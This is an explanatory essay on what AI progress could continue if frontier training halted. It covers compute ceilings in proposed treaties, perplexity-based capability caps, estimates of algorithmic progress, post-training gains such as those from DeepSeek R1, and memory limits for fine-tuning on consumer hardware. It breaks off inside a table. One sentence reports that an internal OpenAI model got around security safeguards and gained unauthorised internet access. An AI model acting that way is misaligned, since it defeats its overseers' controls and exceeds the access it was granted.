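# Fine-tuning and federated learning if frontier AI training stopped

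## What stops and what continues when frontier training halts

In a halt to frontier AI training, no developer trains a new leading model from scratch, but people keep running and modifying existing models. Most proposals for a halt come from researchers and campaigners who fear that very capable AI could escape human control. The idea went untried for years, until two companies adopted limited versions of it in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, postponed its next large training run from November to January. How much AI would still improve under a longer and wider halt depends first on what the halt forbids, and proposals differ on this more than their shared terms suggest.

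### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic steps whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Models take in and produce text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of one. Running a model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The computer passes the tokens so far through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

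Training changes a model's weights. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, takes trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, and has the model predict each one from those before it. After each batch of text, the computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Dean Ball, one of the two interviewers in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, described post-training as the more finicky of the two stages and rather secretive.

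Continued pretraining and distillation don't fit neatly into either stage. Continued pretraining trains an existing base model on a large amount of additional general text, again by predicting the next token. Distillation trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip often used as a standard for comparison, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a single H100 would have needed about a century to train the model.

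Who can adapt a model depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, which it can withdraw. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open, and concluded that no agreement could stop people from using the open ones. People without a large cluster can also pool small machines. In federated learning, each device keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a coordinator, which combines them. In decentralised training, machines in many places train one model over ordinary internet links, regardless of who holds the data.

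### Postponing the next base model

The narrowest kind of halt stops only the pretraining of new base models, and Anthropic's delay is the clearest example. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". In the passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay was meant to protect the weights better against theft and to improve alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if safety work had not gone far enough by January, but he still considers a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the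 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reported. Product releases also continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points to two new Claude models that came out on 9 November, during the delay. Its author also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. He does believe the company postponed something, because its stock-market prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

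A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and chips to post-train them. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a public deception. But this would hardly be a deception, because the announcement covers pretraining, and a company could move its whole cluster to reinforcement learning for six weeks and still comply with it.

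*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation. The rule slows the feedback loop in which AI helps build AI, but does not restrict other uses.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader than Anthropic's delay. It covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, and it followed an episode in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A pause on all training of a model also stops its reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which Anthropic's delay allows.

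### Capping the amount of training

Proposals for international agreements mostly set a ceiling on computation. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such a ceiling a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would either control access to the chips or have the hardware block unauthorised use in very large clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Four of them name a ceiling for training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only one gives a fixed ceiling for post-training. Another gives no number but would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability.

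A ceiling on computation means little until someone decides what counts towards it. Researchers disagree on whether to count only pretraining or to include post-training and the computation used to run the model, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules for frontier AI in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assume that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, although developers were already turning to models that gain capability by reasoning at length when they run.

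The only fixed ceiling on post-training is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A run above 10²² FLOP needs advance notice and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft also requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

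These limits constrain adaptation less than pretraining. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, the same chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the post-training ceiling of 10²³ in about 73 days. The limit on unmonitored hardware therefore makes an illegal pretraining run very slow, but an illegal post-training run would take only a few months. The duty to report is the obstacle to such a run.

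The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever the procedure, so continued pretraining of an old base model falls under the lower ceiling. However, the ceilings apply to each run, and the articles that define and set them do not require successive runs on the same weights to be added together. On a literal reading, a developer could do one permitted run after another on the same model. Inspectors would see each run above 10²² and could refuse it, but no one would have to see the smaller runs.

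Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP that covers a model's whole history, and a second limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the model. A fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to train the original, to fine-tune it and to prepare the fine-tuning data. A distilled model's total includes the training of both student and teacher, so a developer cannot lower the count by distilling a large model into a small one. A developer who wanted to go on training DeepSeek-V3 could add more than 300 times its original computation before reaching Aguirre's ceiling. Under the draft agreement, the largest single run would be about one thirtieth of the original. The draft is more permissive for a model already at 10²⁷ FLOP, because it still allows a run of 10²³ FLOP while Aguirre's ceiling allows no further training.

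### Capping what a model can do

A third approach limits the capability of the resulting models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when AIs above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. Amodei's November essay similarly asks governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. Such a rule needs a measure of capability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026.

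Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token in a test set one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations each time. On a test set of its own program code, OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce new mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is conventional, the typical probability of the right token rose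 from 37% to 40%, then to 47%.

Small steps in log-perplexity have accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki does not claim to know what the next step will bring, but he expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross them only after reaching a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed successive thresholds of this sort, also using perplexity alongside other tests.

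A perplexity cap has one clear advantage over a compute ceiling as a brake on pretraining: it still works when better methods reach the same loss with fewer operations. It does almost nothing to limit post-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. OpenAI's own graph shows nearly the same log-perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes from this that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity cap just below GPT-4's level would have stopped rather little of that progress, even if it had been in force throughout.

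That reading needs some caution. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so an uncorrected comparison could hide real gains in pretraining. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The commentary describes this as doubtful but does not rule it out. OpenAI also used very large clusters for post-training, so the episode is evidence about a halt that leaves those clusters running.

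### Why the border between training and adapting is hard to draw

Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the same weights by the same kind of small numerical step. They differ in the data, the signal that marks a step as good, and the amount of training. None of these differences sharply separates training a new model from modifying an existing one. If a developer trains a two-year-old base model on as much new text as was used to train it originally, the result is in substance a new model, though it is nominally still the old one. Conversely, a distilled student model that starts from random weights is new by any mechanical test, though much of what it can do comes from a teacher model that already existed.

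In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, from May 2025, Pachocki doubted whether pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages. But the 2026 perplexity proposal depends on separating them. There he grants that new methods can blur the phases, but argues that creating a model's latent abilities can still be distinguished from drawing them out later. If that is right, a halt to pretraining would freeze the stock of latent ability, though everyone could still exploit it. The halt would freeze much less if reinforcement learning also creates abilities.

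The table shows how each kind of halt would apply to the three borderline procedures. Several entries are interpretations of texts that do not address the case directly.

| Kind of halt | Large-scale reinforcement learning | Continued pretraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new base models (Anthropic's delay) | Allowed | Unclear: old model, same procedure as pretraining | Allowed into an existing model; doubtful for a large student built from scratch |
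| Compute cap over a model's whole history (Aguirre) | Allowed until the total reaches 10²⁷ FLOP | Same | Training of teacher and student both count |
| Separate post-training cap (Scher and colleagues) | Up to 10²³ FLOP a run, with approval above 10²² | Same, for any model older than the agreement | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP for a new student, 10²³ for an existing model |
| Capability cap | Free if perplexity is the only measure; other tests could restrict it | Allowed until the loss reaches the limit | Allowed until the student reaches the limit |
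| Commodity hardware only | No ban, but little capacity | No ban, but little capacity | Mostly small students |

The last row describes a hardware limit that would probably result from uneven enforcement. An agreement that shut or closely supervised every data centre would still leave gaming computers, office workstations and phones in private hands. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis of enforcement. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", so a network of home machines with more capacity than 16 H100s would break its rules, but those rules would be hard to enforce.

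### What lies outside any training ban

Even a ban on every change to the weights would leave much of an AI system open to improvement. Pretraining and post-training set the weights, but the abilities of a system in use also depend on four other layers. The first is the computation that the operator uses for each answer. The second is the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The third is the context, which consists of the instructions, documents and worked examples that the model receives with a task. The fourth is the surroundings, such as databases, interfaces and office routines that people rebuild so that AI can work with them.

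A moratorium on data centres restricts the first three layers but barely affects the others, which consist of text files, ordinary code and working habits. Satellites cannot detect these, and trying out a new scaffold takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a new model. The draft agreement does not cover them either, because its definition of the methods behind frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that does not change parameters. Suppose a fixed model completes some task half the time. Given two independent attempts and a program that recognises a correct result, it succeeds 75% of the time, using about twice the computation to run and no further training.

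The upper layers may improve less than this suggests. The easy gains may come first and later ones may shrink, so useful capability might double or triple in total but not rise tenfold. Testing scaffolds requires inference compute, which a moratorium would make scarce. Some designs, especially large teams of cooperating AI agents, may not work until the underlying models improve, so freezing the bottom layer could hold back the top one too.

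Suppose the weights of a model as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, two leading models of 2026, were open to everyone. Each year, a team could spend about one hundredth of the model's original training computation on changing the weights. People could freely improve scaffolds and interfaces, reorganise companies around the model, and run it more efficiently. How much more slowly would capabilities and economic output grow over one year, five years and beyond than if frontier training had continued?

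The allowance of one hundredth permits far more compute for some models than for others. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about three weeks on the assumptions above. For a model at Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP it is 10²⁵, a hundred times what the draft agreement permits in one post-training run. The same 16 chips would need twenty years for that, so a team using its full allowance on a frontier model would need a data centre.

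This leaves two cases that need separate answers. In the data-centre case, nobody pretrains a new frontier base model, but large clusters may run existing models and post-train them, including with large-scale reinforcement learning. In the commodity case, people adapt existing models only on consumer graphics cards, workstations, laptops and phones, singly or linked together, and what they can do depends on those machines' memory and speed. A cluster of 16 H100s is too small for the data-centre case and too expensive for the commodity case. In both cases, modest continued pretraining counts as adaptation, but continued pretraining on the scale of the original run does not, because it would produce a new base model even if the model kept its old name.

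## How much AI progress has depended on training compute

Both cases rule out pretraining new frontier base models, the step that has used most of the training compute. How much a halt would slow AI progress therefore depends on how much past progress came from larger training runs and how much came from better methods. Researchers estimate these shares using growth accounting, a method from economics. Economists first credit growth to additional labour and capital, then attribute the rest to productivity. In AI, the measured input is training compute, and the rest is usually called algorithmic progress, although it also includes better data.

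### Effective compute

Effective compute E is physical training compute T multiplied by an efficiency factor A:

E = A × T

If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, A triples. A developer who uses the same compute as before then gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with three times as much.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year if efficiency triples annually, and 50-fold if efficiency grows tenfold. Physical compute accounts for 59% of that growth in the first case and 41% in the second, measured on a log scale because the two factors multiply. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses an even split between compute and software,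 which it assumes for convenience rather than measures.

The largest runs have not always produced the best models, however. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If compute had grown fivefold each year, they would have reached 56 times as much. An account based on the largest runs therefore overstates how much of the recent progress at the frontier came from compute.

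### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

To measure efficiency, researchers first need a scale of capability that lasts longer than a single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best reproduced the scores:

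score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues then split capability into a part that comes from training compute F and a part b that stands for the quality of the methods:

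C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is the gain from more compute when the methods stay the same. The estimate comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within one generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

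By this estimate, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant training compute, a little more than half the observed pace. Those methods mostly reached users in newly pretrained models, so the 0.3 figure is not a reliable estimate of the speed of progress under a halt.

The sixfold figure is also sensitive to small changes in k, because it depends on k exponentially. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why more compute seemed to improve performance so little in the Llama 3.1 family.

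Higher estimates often measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median fall of 16-fold a year and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Unlike leaders, followers can distil a model that already exists, and compute counts usually leave out what was used to train that model. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought the estimate was too high even for catch-up. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models rely partly on compute used at inference, which a count of training compute misses.

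Estimates vary partly because there are very few models to compare. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹²-fold, or more than 200 million-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this as an example of how comparing models this way can fail. The estimates it collects range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Developers seldom disclose training compute and disclose almost nothing about how much of it goes into post-training. An earlier, widely cited estimate of threefold a year assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to the researcher Parker Whitfill, correcting for that could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

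### Most gains in pretraining need a new pretraining run

Cleaner training text or a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) does not improve a model that has already been trained. Estimating the effect of a halt therefore means dividing the efficiency factor into gains that require a new base model and gains that developers can apply to an old one. Published estimates mostly measure gains that require a new base model.

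In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested what those gains consist of. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each for every stage of the period from 2019 to 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two factors would give.

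This matters for a halt because a developer can continue pretraining an old base model on better data, up to whatever limit applies, but cannot easily change its architecture. How much of the twelvefold gain this would recover is unknown, since Patel and Han trained every model from scratch. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

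Some gains seem to depend on scale as well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 by measuring the effects of individual inventions. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. They then measured how many times more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is the component's compute-equivalent gain. Most components gave a gain of less than two times. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM architecture to Transformers, gave a gain of 7.9 times, compared with 21.7 times if the separate gains are multiplied.

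That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's lead grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lenient loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. A Transformer without the refinements added since 2017 also did worse than a modern one, but that gap stayed nearly constant.

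Extrapolating these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's compute level for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text, contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale together contribute only 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be just 20-fold, which would mean that algorithmic progress has been slow for developers with little compute.

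The measured rate of efficiency improvement even depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. In discussing an earlier version, which gave a total above 20,000-fold, Epoch AI objected that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extended to 10²³. The experiments also left out data and post-training. Capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs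 might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, and considers an extreme model in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them. The bias is plausible, but experiments on such small models cannot show how large it is at the frontier.

If this dependence on compute is real, a halt would hold back algorithmic progress as well as compute. Ideas for better pretraining would accumulate unused, and researchers confined to small runs would have trouble telling which were good. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Small runs can also make good ideas look bad. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes tests in which methods that depend on compute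 brought minimal benefit or did harm, and suggests that some advances help only in larger runs. Post-training is less exposed to this problem because researchers can try a new method directly on the finished model they want to improve.

### What better post-training added at a fixed pretraining budget

The closest thing to a direct test compares models that used the same amount of pretraining compute but were post-trained at different times. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the existing evaluations came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. The new ones cover open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Many of the models share a base model. Meta's Llama 3 8B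 alone accounts for 633 entries in the part of the leaderboard data that the paper divides by date.

For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They preferred this to the highest score because single records are unreliable. For example, one derivative of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark and 48% on difficult mathematics, while the next best derivatives of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. The high-scoring model has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests it was tuned for benchmarks, but they did not investigate the cause. Such an outlier is not good evidence of what post-training can normally achieve.

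The boundary has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining FLOP. The curve starts at y₀, can rise by at most L, and never falls as compute increases. To make it follow the best models and not the average, the fitting procedure penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point equally far below it.

Zhang and colleagues then divided the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If post-training had raised the attainable score, noticeably more than 2% of the newer models would have scored above the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of the 2% target.

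| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Stable |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Rose early, then settled |
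| MATH Level 5 | The hardest class of competition problems | 53.9% | Kept rising |

The budget in the table, 10²⁴ FLOP, is also the ceiling for new models in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A separate comparison with untreated base models fits the same pattern. The base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training could add little there, but they were far below it on mathematics and instruction following.

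The models released after the leaderboard closed also mostly stayed under the old boundaries, again with mathematics as the main exception. In mathematics, the boundary rose chiefly for models with a lot of pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues saw little sign of a general rise among those with less. This is discouraging for the commodity case, in which people would mostly adapt small models.

Another of their results looks far more encouraging for small models, but some of the improvement may come from pretraining that a halt would forbid. In a fit by number of parameters, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This fit holds size constant but lets pretraining compute vary, so a newer model of the same size may have been trained on many times more text.

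The leaderboard's software scored the four benchmarks with stable boundaries (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MUSR) as multiple choice, by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the listed answers. The model wrote out its answer only in MATH and IFEval. The four stable results therefore show that post-training did little to improve the answers a model can give immediately, but they are almost no evidence about answers that follow a long chain of reasoning. They may well underestimate what a fixed base model could do on GPQA if it could reason at length before answering.

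Contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data, could distort the mathematics result in the other direction. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, did better on its problems than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). However, all the models were newer than MATH-500, so the check would have missed leakage that inflated both scores.

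### Successive releases from one base model

DeepSeek-V3 shows more clearly what post-training can do for one large model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It made R1 from the same base model, mainly with reinforcement learning, and released an updated R1 in May 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 39% for V3 to 80% for R1 and 91% for the update. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the more reliable GPQA questions, it rose from 59% to 72% and then 81%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of short facts, the three models scored 25%, 30% and 28%.

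Within half a year, post-training more than doubled the mathematics score but barely changed factual recall. The GPQA result also supports the suspicion about multiple-choice scoring, because the boundary moved a long way once the model could reason in writing. Part of the gain came from extra computation during use, as the updated R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, against 12,000 for its predecessor. V3.1, released in August 2025, doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because DeepSeek first trained the base model on about 840 billion more tokens, or 6% of the original amount.

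DeepSeek disclosed that change, but users of closed models can't generally tell whether a new version uses an old base model. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 1.81 in June 2024 to 1.97 in October under the same name, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 2.22 with extended reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77, o1 2.28 and o3 2.51. These gains would be striking examples of post-training if each series shared one base model, but the names don't establish that. Epoch AI's essay on software progress says there is some chance that o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, a much larger model.

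### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, about as much as the frontier normally gained in a year.

Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which developers learned to train around September 2024. Until then, most language models had received about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. The new methods achieved the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure varies between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million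 and $2 million.

The comparison shows that progress at the frontier did not require every new model to have a larger training run than the last. OpenAI may still have needed new pretraining to make GPT-5, because a smaller base model can still be a new one. The comparison also doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering, because Epoch AI counted only the final training run. It estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that probably paid for the experiments needed to get the new post-training methods working. A halt in the data-centre case would allow such experiments, but in the commodity case nobody could repeat them at close to that scale.

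The timing also suggests that part of the gain came because post-training started as such a small share of training compute that developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning training that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much additional compute as scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected the pace to last little more than a year, and the next generation of GPT to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

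In the data-centre case, a halt would postpone that limit because the clusters that now pretrain new models would be free for post-training. Developers would still need suitable training tasks and time for experiments. Epoch AI thinks shortages of both had already kept OpenAI from applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

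## What commodity hardware can run and train

On commodity hardware, memory is a harder limit than speed. A slow machine eventually finishes a job, but a model that does not fit in memory runs very slowly or not at all.

### Memory for running a model

At 16 bits, the usual precision for a finished model, each parameter takes 2 bytes. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits, so a parameter takes 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. In practice, a 4-bit model is slightly larger than this, because each small group of weights also needs a scale and an offset to turn the rounded values back into approximate weights. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) used groups of 64 weights in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*. Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter in its analysis of which models fit on gaming cards.

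The weights share memory with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the computer doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 at the time of Epoch AI's analysis, has 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI sets aside about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB for other software, which leaves room for a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter.

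Reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens the cache grows to about 16 GB, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits drops to about 25 billion parameters. Several techniques can shrink the cache. A card can also run a model too big for its memory by keeping some weights in the computer's main memory, but the model then runs considerably more slowly.

### Memory for training

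Training has to store more than the weights. For each parameter it computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The usual optimiser, Adam, also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. In the common mixed-precision recipe, the computer calculates with 16-bit weights but applies the small updates to a more exact 32-bit copy. Per parameter, this adds up to

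2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (exact copy) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16 bytes

*MobileFineTuner* (2025) cites the same rule of thumb, 16 GB per billion parameters, but some training methods need less. *FedKRSO* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for a 7-billion-parameter model at 58 GB, or about 8 bytes per parameter. That is roughly enough to store the weight, the gradient and both optimizer averages at 16 bits each.

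Activations come on top. These are the intermediate results of the forward pass, the run through the network from input to output, and the backward pass needs them to calculate the gradients. They grow with the length of the text and the number of examples in a step. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only the inputs to selected blocks of the network and recalculating the rest when needed. For a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters and 36 blocks, trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, Geyko and colleagues found that peak memory in megabytes follows

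M(K) = 8.1 × 36/K + 282 × K + 3,610

where K is the number of blocks recalculated together. With one block at a time, training needs about 4.2 GB. If the formula holds for all 36 blocks at once, it would need nearly 14 GB.

Adapters save far more. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

adapted matrix = W + B × A

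The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, while a pair of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Only the pair needs gradients and running averages. In 2023 Dettmers and colleagues introduced QLoRA, which combines such adapters with a frozen 4-bit model, and training on small devices now commonly starts from this combination. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) trained 14.9 million adapter parameters on a model of 4 billion. Even at 16 bytes each, these adapter parameters would take only 0.24 GB. These memory figures don't show whether so few parameters can learn what a user wants.

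| Memory needed | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
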